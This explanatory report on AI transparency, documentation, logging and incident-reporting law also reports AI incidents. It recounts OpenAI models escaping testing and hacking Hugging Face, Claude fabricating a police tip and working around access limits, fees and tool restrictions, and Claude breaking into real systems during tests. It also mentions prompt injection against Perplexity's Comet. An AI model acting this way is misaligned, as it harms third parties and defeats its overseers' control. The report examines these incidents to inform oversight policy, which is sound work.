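The rules on when the duty applies contain a clearer double standard. Public authorities in the EU must give reasons for their decisions whether or not they use a computer. Article 15 entitles Anna to an explanation from a private bank if a machine refuses her, but not if an officer refuses her on a hunch. A bank that wants to avoid explaining its scores therefore has some incentive to give an officer the final decision, even if the officer nearly always agrees with the machine.

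## Documents and safety cases that developers must produce

To check why the bank refused Anna, an authority needs to know how the scoring program works, how the developer tested it and which version rejected her. Most of this information can come only from the developer, and only if someone recorded it at the time. Several laws therefore require developers to document their systems, often before selling them. The most detailed documents are usually not public.

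### The EU's files, instructions and summaries

The AI Act sets out the main duties in three articles. Articles 11 and 13 are among the postponed rules for high-risk systems, while Article 53, on general-purpose models, already applies.

| Document | What the developer must write down | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file for a high-risk system (Article 11) | Purpose, design choices, training data, test results, risk management, human oversight, later changes | Authorities, and the outside body that checks the product where the law requires one |
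| Instructions for a high-risk system (Article 13) | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, how to interpret the output and supervise the system | Deployers, and in many cases the public |
| Technical file for a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Architecture, training process and data, computing power, energy use, test results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for firms that build on the model (Article 53) | What the model can and cannot do, and how to integrate it | Those firms |
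| Training summary (Article 53) | The content used to train the model, in outline | Everyone |

In the technical file for Anna's scoring program, the developer would explain why it awarded points for time at the same address and where it got the records of past loans it used to set them. The file would also contain test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign. The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on sale.

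The bank gets only the instructions, which must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Where appropriate, they must state how well the program performs for particular groups of people. If its scores are less reliable for recent immigrants, the loan officer should be able to learn this from the instructions and review those cases more carefully. Providers must also put the instructions in the EU's public database, except in areas such as policing and border control, so Anna could eventually read them too.

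For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance. An authority may therefore not open the technical file until someone complains. By then the provider can't easily fabricate signed test reports from three years earlier, but the tests may have been poor.

Article 53 has an exemption for developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence. Unless the model poses "systemic risk", they don't have to produce the technical file or the information for other firms. They still have to publish the training summary, the only document in the table that Article 53 itself makes public. (California has a separate law on training data.)

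### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It explains why the test results show that the system is safe, which a technical file can fail to do even with hundreds of pages of accurate results. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs.

The invented driverless taxi from the transparency assessment can serve as an example. Its company claims that the taxi is safe on city streets at up to 50 km/h, and breaks this down into smaller claims that are easier to support. One of them might look like this:

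1. Claim: the taxi can stop for a pedestrian standing in the road ahead.
2. Argument: it will stop in time if it detects the pedestrian from further away than its stopping distance.
3. Evidence: in track tests, the taxi detected every dummy pedestrian from at least 30 metres. It took half a second to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared, so it needed about 21 metres to stop.
4. Assumptions: the road is dry, the brakes are in good order, and real pedestrians are as easy to detect as the dummies.

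(The stopping distance is the speed times the reaction time, plus the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, that is 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ 14.)

Writing down the assumptions lets a reviewer challenge them. If rain halves the braking rate, the taxi needs about 35 metres to stop and the claim fails. The company could limit the taxi to 40 km/h on wet roads, which would cut the stopping distance to about 23 metres, and add this limit to the claim. The reviewer should also look for dangers that the argument leaves out. If a child runs out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead, the taxi cannot stop in time, however good its sensors are. The company needs a separate argument for that case, perhaps that the taxi slows down when passing parked vans.

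A driverless taxi company's record of miles without a crash is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a fleet covers *n* miles without a death, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* deaths per mile, at the usual 95% confidence level. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so the company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its taxis have a lower death rate. It would arguably have to restart the count after a major software update.

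Safety cases can also give false comfort, because the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave later found that the people responsible for the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. Safety cases therefore need a reviewer who is independent of the company and willing to reject the argument.

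OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases for its AI models.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

Vehicle rules have traditionally relied on pass-or-fail tests, such as stopping within a set distance from a set speed. These tests work well for brakes, but nobody can list every situation that a driverless car will meet, and a manufacturer could tune its software to any list that regulators published.

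The regulation adopted in June 2026 takes a different approach. A co-chair of the group that drafted it told the UN forum in March that it relied more on the safety case, the safety management system and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Tests still matter, mainly as evidence for the safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must support their case with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads.

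While the safety case is about the vehicle, the safety management system covers how the company's engineers look for hazards, who approves software changes and what happens when a fault appears in cars on the road. Auditors check this system because a safety case can go out of date. For example, if an update doubles the taxi's reaction time to one second, its stopping distance on a dry road rises from 21 to about 28 metres, which leaves almost no margin. A good management system ensures that somebody notices this and revises the safety case before the update reaches the cars.

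The forum adopted two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of the 1958 agreement on mutual recognition. The other is a global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement, and each country must implement it through its own rules, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The approach could reach the United States and China through this second text. China's representative described a national regulation based on it but with more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

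China's additions suggest a weakness in safety cases, since two authorities can read the same argument and disagree about whether it is good enough. A braking test gives much the same result in every country. The drafters are writing guidance on what evidence to expect, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that this guidance was still a draft when they adopted the regulations.

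Mutual recognition makes this more serious. During drafting, Switzerland asked whether authorities that accept an approval from abroad would also have to meet the regulation's expertise requirements. The British representative answered that only the authority granting the approval would. A manufacturer could therefore take its safety case to the most lenient qualified authority and then sell the car in countries whose officials have never assessed it. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, seems right to describe the rules as a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

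### What California and New York make developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires documents that anyone can read, whereas an EU technical file or a carmaker's safety case is not normally public. The Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*.

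These large developers publish a safety framework that sets out their approach to catastrophic risk. The law reserves that term for severe harm, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires the framework to state the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities dangerous and what it does when a model reaches them. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased models and the company's internal use of them, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The company must review it at least once a year.

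Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, stating what the model is for and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. Many companies already publish much of this in a system card, a document released with a model that describes how they tested it and what they found. Under the law, a system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

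Under the California law, a large developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework (Counsel Stack, *California Statutes*, 2026). This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little, because the law doesn't say how safe a model must be. Before the bill passed, an analysis for the California State Assembly called it "very light-touch". The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

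Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. As in California, large developers will have to publish a safety framework and reports on new models. The main difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

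### What model developers disclose

The best measure of what model developers make public is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model.) The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover its use and effects after release.

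Two researchers scored each indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could then correct the results or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
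| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | The companies in seven cases, the researchers in six |

Companies' transparency scores in 2025 ranged from 14, for Midjourney and xAI, to 95, for IBM. Companies disclosed least about what went into their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points in that area. Only four of the 13 companies both tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so outsiders can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

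The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. They also added companies that scored badly. The six reports the researchers compiled themselves scored about half as much as those from companies, partly because a company can disclose new information in its report.

Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 OpenAI named its computing provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

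The index also provides evidence that openness and transparency differ. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but scored only 32 and 26. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products.

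These scores can't show whether the new laws work, since the researchers finished before SB 53 took effect and before the EU could fine model developers. They expect the EU's training summary to raise scores in later editions, but note that the AI Act requires little other public disclosure from model developers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a newer review of 13 organisations, found uneven progress and warned that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure.

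### What agent developers disclose

A model's system card may reveal little about an agent built on that model. An agent can use tools, store information and act on websites, and it can fail in ways that don't show up when testers only ask the model questions. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the newest edition, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for documents about the agents themselves. They recorded 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025, but gave no overall scores.

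Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety fields across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and only four agents had their own system card. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot and Manus had information in just one.

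Perplexity's Comet, a web browser that carries out tasks for its user, was among the most autonomous agents in the index, and users had little chance to step in once it had started. The researchers found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no testing by outsiders, although security researchers had found ways for a malicious web page to give it commands. HubSpot, which sells tools for building business agents, disclosed that a security firm had tested its product, but not the firm's methods or results.

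The first edition of the index covered more agents in less depth and used different criteria, so comparing the two editions doesn't give a reliable trend. Both found large gaps on safety.

### What the scores leave out

Both indices record what companies disclose without verifying it. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of the agents, and Wan and colleagues could still award the point to a developer that published a false figure for its computing power. A missing disclosure doesn't prove bad practice either, since a company may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing the results.

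The totals in the Foundation Model Transparency Index also hide differences in importance, because disclosing the water used in training counts as much as disclosing a risk evaluation before release. Companies can write their disclosures to suit the scorers. Almost all of IBM's followed the format of the researchers' examples. That may have made them clearer, but a high score doesn't show that they helped anyone make a decision. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that benchmark results may be useful to researchers or customers but probably mean little to investors or policymakers.

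Someone with access to the company has to check whether its statements are true. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but as enacted it doesn't require an independent audit. In September 2026 California passed two laws that could make such audits more credible (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). One sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers.

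## Recording what the system did and reporting failures

A safety case is an argument that a system will behave safely, but after an accident, investigators need to know what the system did. The best evidence is often a log that the company under suspicion controls. Laws therefore require companies to keep such logs and to report serious failures without being asked.

### One collision, three recorders

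Suppose a privately owned car with an automated driving system brakes hard for a plastic bag, and a van hits it from behind. The owner says the car was driving itself, but the manufacturer thinks the owner pressed the brake.

Most new cars have a simple event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data when it detects a crash. Cars that drive themselves also need to store data about the automated system. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a record of when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. A full decision log, which roughly corresponds to level 4 for investigators in IEEE 7001, also contains what the software detected and why it acted.

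| Recorder | What it might contain | What investigators learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crash recorder | Speed fell from 50 to 15 km/h in 1.5 seconds; brakes on; seat belt fastened | The car braked hard before the van hit it | Who or what braked |
| Automated-driving data storage | System on since 14:02; emergency manoeuvre at 14:31:07; no action by the driver | The owner is right | Why the system braked |
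| Full decision log | Object ahead classified as a child; braking chosen over steering; software version | The software mistook a bag for a child | Why it made that mistake, and whether better testing would have caught it |

The automated-driving data would settle the dispute between the owner and the manufacturer, but an engineer would need the decision log to fix the fault.

The ordinary recorder can also miss a collision. It typically saves data only if an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes by about 8 km/h or more within 150 milliseconds. If a cyclist, rather than a van, had run into the car, the impact would probably have been too weak for the recorder to save any data.

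This weakness affects reporting too, because the new UN rules on automated driving use crash-recorder triggers to define some of the events that manufacturers must report. In a working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, associations of vehicle makers and suppliers warned that several triggers are unreliable signs of a crash in heavy vehicles. A trigger based on sudden deceleration, for example, is too sensitive to use for storing detailed data over several months. The group that drafted the UN rules has listed data storage as an area to improve.

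### What the AI Act requires companies to log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help providers and deployers monitor how it works. The 2026 delay also applies to this requirement.

The Act mostly lets the provider decide what to log. It sets specific requirements only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result, but they don't have to include why the system found a match.

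Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

Six months is a short time to keep logs if someone wants to contest a decision. CK's dispute over her Austrian phone contract lasted more than five years. A credit agency should conclude that its purpose requires keeping logs for longer, but it makes that judgement itself, and data protection law gives it a defensible reason to delete them early because they contain a lot of personal data.

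### When several companies hold the evidence

The phrase "under their control" is another problem. Anna's refusal involved a phone company that reported a missed payment, an agency that used that report to calculate a score, and a bank that compared the score with its threshold. Each company could keep a perfect log of its own part without anyone having a record of the whole decision.

Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, explain that companies using an outside AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds applied afterwards. The supplier may also update or replace the model. If Anna complained in autumn about a refusal in spring, the bank could resubmit her application and get a different answer without knowing which change caused the difference.

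Software agents make reconstruction harder because they act on what they read, and other people write much of it. A useful log of an agent would need to contain:

- the instructions it received, and from whom
- the model version, and the tools and permissions it had
- the web pages, files and messages it read before acting
- each action, with the time, the exact content sent and the response
- any point at which a human approved or stopped something

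What the agent read is worth recording because a malicious page can contain commands that the agent follows, as security researchers found with Perplexity's browser. If the agent deals with other companies' systems, a shared reference number for the task would let investigators match the logs. The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping, though the experiments with hints show that it can leave out what influenced the agent.

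None of this helps if the company can secretly edit the log. The company could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an outside body, which would reveal later changes without exposing the contents.

### How a crash report reaches the public

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance systems. The current version of this requirement, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and expires three years after it was issued.

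A company must report a crash if the system was on, or someone tried to switch it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company therefore can't leave out a crash just because the software handed control back a second before impact. Nor would the pedal finding in the Katy case, by itself, have excused Tesla from reporting.

The company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or any vehicle involved struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For fully automated systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing, and many minor crashes go into a monthly report. The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, and an unverified allegation in a lawsuit or news story counts as notice. A company that doesn't yet have all the information must send what it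 has and update the report later.

NHTSA uses the reports to decide what to look into. It can then ask for data from the car's recorder or open a defect investigation, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech (2021). Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Most of each report becomes public. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA can reject a claim.

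The list is short, but it covers the most useful parts of the report. Without them, a reader can learn that a car hit a cyclist on a dry road in Austin, but not how it happened, whether the software should have been driving there, or whether the same version had crashed in the same way before. A company can have good reasons to keep a version name confidential, but it seems harder to justify treating an account of a collision that witnesses saw on a public street as a trade secret.

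### Reporting other incidents

Rules for other AI systems give the public much less.

| Rule | What triggers a report | First deadline | Recipient | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | None required |
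| AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The deadlines in the table run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so it can't investigate indefinitely before reporting, but it can send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. A deployer that discovers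 a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system for spotting harmful patterns. Reports of near misses would also help authorities spot these patterns, but Article 73 covers only incidents that led to harm. Like Article 86, Article 73 will have little effect until the high-risk rules begin to apply.

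The duty to report incidents already applies to general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report that its models hacked Hugging Face, but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in future. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

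California's definition is narrower still. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent that causes problems on someone else's website will rarely meet this definition.

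Manufacturers of driverless vehicles report to the vehicle authorities under the UN regulation. The draft guidance contains reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, which should make reports from different manufacturers easier to compare. Much of the practical detail is unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group has listed in-service monitoring and reporting for amendment or improvement, and that SAE, an engineering standards body, wanted the guidance to clarify when a performance problem amounts to an unreasonable risk. Manufacturers will have some room to decide that a problem does not meet that threshold.

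### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

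The next day Cruise briefed several agencies and filed a report with NHTSA that described the collision but not the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. The firm found that Cruise's staff had meant to play officials the full video and let them draw their own conclusions. Connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it clearly, and the staff didn't mention the dragging aloud.

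California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen only the part of the video up to the first stop. It learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the complete footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV everything. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, partly because it found Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

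The fines came later:

- California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, along with a plan to correct its reporting.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The prosecutors deferred the criminal case on condition that the company kept to the agreement.

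The total of about $2.1 million was small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits, which took its driverless cars off California's roads, did far more damage.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators, and found no evidence that staff had set out to deceive them. The firm's account is plausible, though readers may discount it because Cruise commissioned the report. In some ways it is more worrying than deliberate deception, because the car had recorded what it did and officials still missed the most important fact, which nobody at Cruise thought it was their job to tell them.

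It probably would have helped if one agency could have compared its version with another's, but a better recorder would have made no difference. The dragging also belonged in the narrative, which companies can still ask NHTSA to keep from the public. If the narrative is withheld, a journalist or a witness can't notice what it leaves out.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Just before midnight on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, used a Philadelphia police website to send in a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. In it, the model claimed to have seen a person "matching the description" near the scene and asked the police to get in touch.

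Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. According to the police chronology in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026), Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached a detective.

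Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared two days later. It describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a fee or an access token to reach data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's own web tool

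The Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of this as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. The company notified each agency, briefed the White House, and said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

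In their statement, the police pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Rosenberg (2026) reported in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials also met Anthropic representatives.

The police were warned 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72. The last nine days are hard to excuse, since a phone call would have been enough. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only those nine days. To shorten the first 72, the company would have had to check its logs sooner or block the form in the first place.

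Searching the logs is a large job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth, from January, which the company discovered only in August while collecting material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The result is somewhat reassuring, but it would be useful for someone outside the company to test how many planted incidents such a scan would miss.

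The victims are unlikely to report such failures themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in July that none of the organisations in the first three cases had noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them. Anthropic seems to have reported the Philadelphia tip by choice. The tip hurt nobody, so it doesn't appear to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, and the EU's reporting duties are poorly suited to a spam-filtered form in Pennsylvania.

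The report also withholds the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are fair reasons, but outsiders could check Anthropic's account of this case against a second account only because the Philadelphia police issued their own statement.

### Whether crash data allow fair comparison

NHTSA's published reports don't allow reliable safety comparisons among driverless cars or between them and human drivers, mainly because they include crash counts but not the miles driven. A company with ten times as many cars can have more crashes even if each car is safer.

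Companies also differ in how much they know about their cars' crashes. A car that sends data to its maker after every bump will generate more reports than one whose maker hears about crashes from customers. Human drivers rarely report minor damage such as a scraped bumper.

The definition of a crash adds to the problem because it includes any impact that allegedly causes damage or injury, whoever was at fault. Marsh (2026), in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, complained to NHTSA that this counts many events that manufacturers can't influence. Marsh runs a company in the field, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he is right that a driverless car can't do much about being hit while parked. Excluding such crashes would create a worse problem, though, because companies would then decide which crashes were their fault. They could blame the other driver for a rear-end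 collision, for example, even though a car that brakes for plastic bags is often hit from behind.

Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis, publishes its mileage as well as its crashes. Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

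Waymo's comparison depends heavily on its benchmark, which its researchers build from police records of human crashes in the areas where its cars operate. They adjust it for the type of road and for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA has estimated that police records miss about a third of injury crashes, so 100 recorded crashes would mean about 150 real ones. A fleet with 82% fewer than 150 would have 27. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be 100, and 27 would still be 73% fewer. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is therefore too large for this one assumption to explain.

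Insurance claims provide a useful check because they don't depend on police records. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo and colleagues compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers, and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The insurer Swiss Re supplied the human data, but Waymo employees co-wrote the paper, so the comparison is only partly independent.

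The academic study *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) found that automated vehicles generally had a lower chance of an accident than human drivers in similar situations, but a higher chance at dawn or dusk and when turning. Abdel-Aty and Ding worked from crash records without knowing how many miles the cars had driven in each situation. A fleet that turns often will have many crashes while turning, even if it turns safely. The result is therefore weak evidence that the cars turn badly, though it is a good reason to ask companies for more data.

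Adjusting crash counts for mileage alone can also mislead. Tesla has long published figures in which cars using Autopilot crash less often per mile than other cars. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, found that most of this advantage disappeared when he also adjusted for road type, because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway.

Waymo's claim about injuries looks sound, but it doesn't apply to other companies or to driver assistance. Deaths are too rare for a confident comparison, even over 270 million miles. Waymo also still supplies the mileage figures. NHTSA could fix this cheaply by requiring every company to report its mileage by city and type of road, and auditing a sample.

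### Whether penalties discourage candour

A company that expects punishment for every failure has a reason to look less hard for failures. It can log less, search its logs less often, or have a lawyer write accurate reports that contain almost no information. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, and its disclosures angered police and led to questions from the EU. A competitor may conclude that it is safer not to do such a search.

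Aviation dealt with this problem half a century ago. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to failures like this. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, warns the industry about hazards and puts reports in a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have the power to punish, generally can't use the reports against the people who wrote them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation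 within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty, although it can still record the violation.

The protection would not have covered Cruise, because it excludes accidents and crimes, for which aviation has compulsory reporting and independent investigators. Cruise's penalties were mostly for what it told regulators, not for the crash. Punishing false or incomplete reports encourages candour, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also makes it an offence to withhold safety information.

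Leniency is better suited to near misses. The Philadelphia tip, for example, did no damage and might have prompted other developers to add "don't submit forms" to their own instructions. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This offers a little reassurance, but it does not waive any penalty.

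The comparison with aviation is imperfect, because a pilot who reports a mistake is protecting their licence and usually their own safety too. A driverless car has no pilot, and its near misses are recorded in the logs of a company that may worry more about its investors than its regulator. Under a separate FAA programme for companies, an airline can avoid a fine if it promptly discloses a violation and fixes it. Something similar could work for AI developers if they had to let an outsider check the fix. It would also need a neutral body like NASA to receive the reports. Neither the EU's AI Office nor NHTSA is neutral in this way, because both can penalise the companies that report to them.

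## Opening systems to public inspection, and the grounds for secrecy

Most logs, safety cases and incident reports pass between a company and an authority without the public seeing them. Openness would mean publishing them by default. Governments can also list systems in a public register, developers can release a system for anyone to examine, and vetted outsiders can inspect one under supervision. Companies and authorities usually object that openness would expose trade secrets, help people game the system, or compromise security or privacy.

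### Britain's register of government algorithms

The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *High standards can help unleash the potential of AI* (2020) summarised a year-long review of AI in public services and stated, "On openness, government is failing." The Committee had found it extremely difficult to find out where public bodies used AI. It asked for better disclosure but not for a new law.

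The government's main response was the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template it published in November 2021. Public bodies fill it in to explain how and why they use a tool, and the government posts the completed records online. The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public.

In 2023 the Committee on Standards in Public Life asked ministers, regulators and public bodies what they had done since its review. Its follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, summarises their replies. On disclosure, the government pointed to the new standard. The Committee said it was reporting the replies and not assessing government policy.

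There were few transparency records to assess at first. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, so public bodies had published only about six in the standard's first two and a half years. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website.

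Most of the growth came after February 2024, when the government announced that central departments would have to publish records. The requirement is a policy, not a law, but the government enforces it through spending controls when a team asks for money for a tool, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*.

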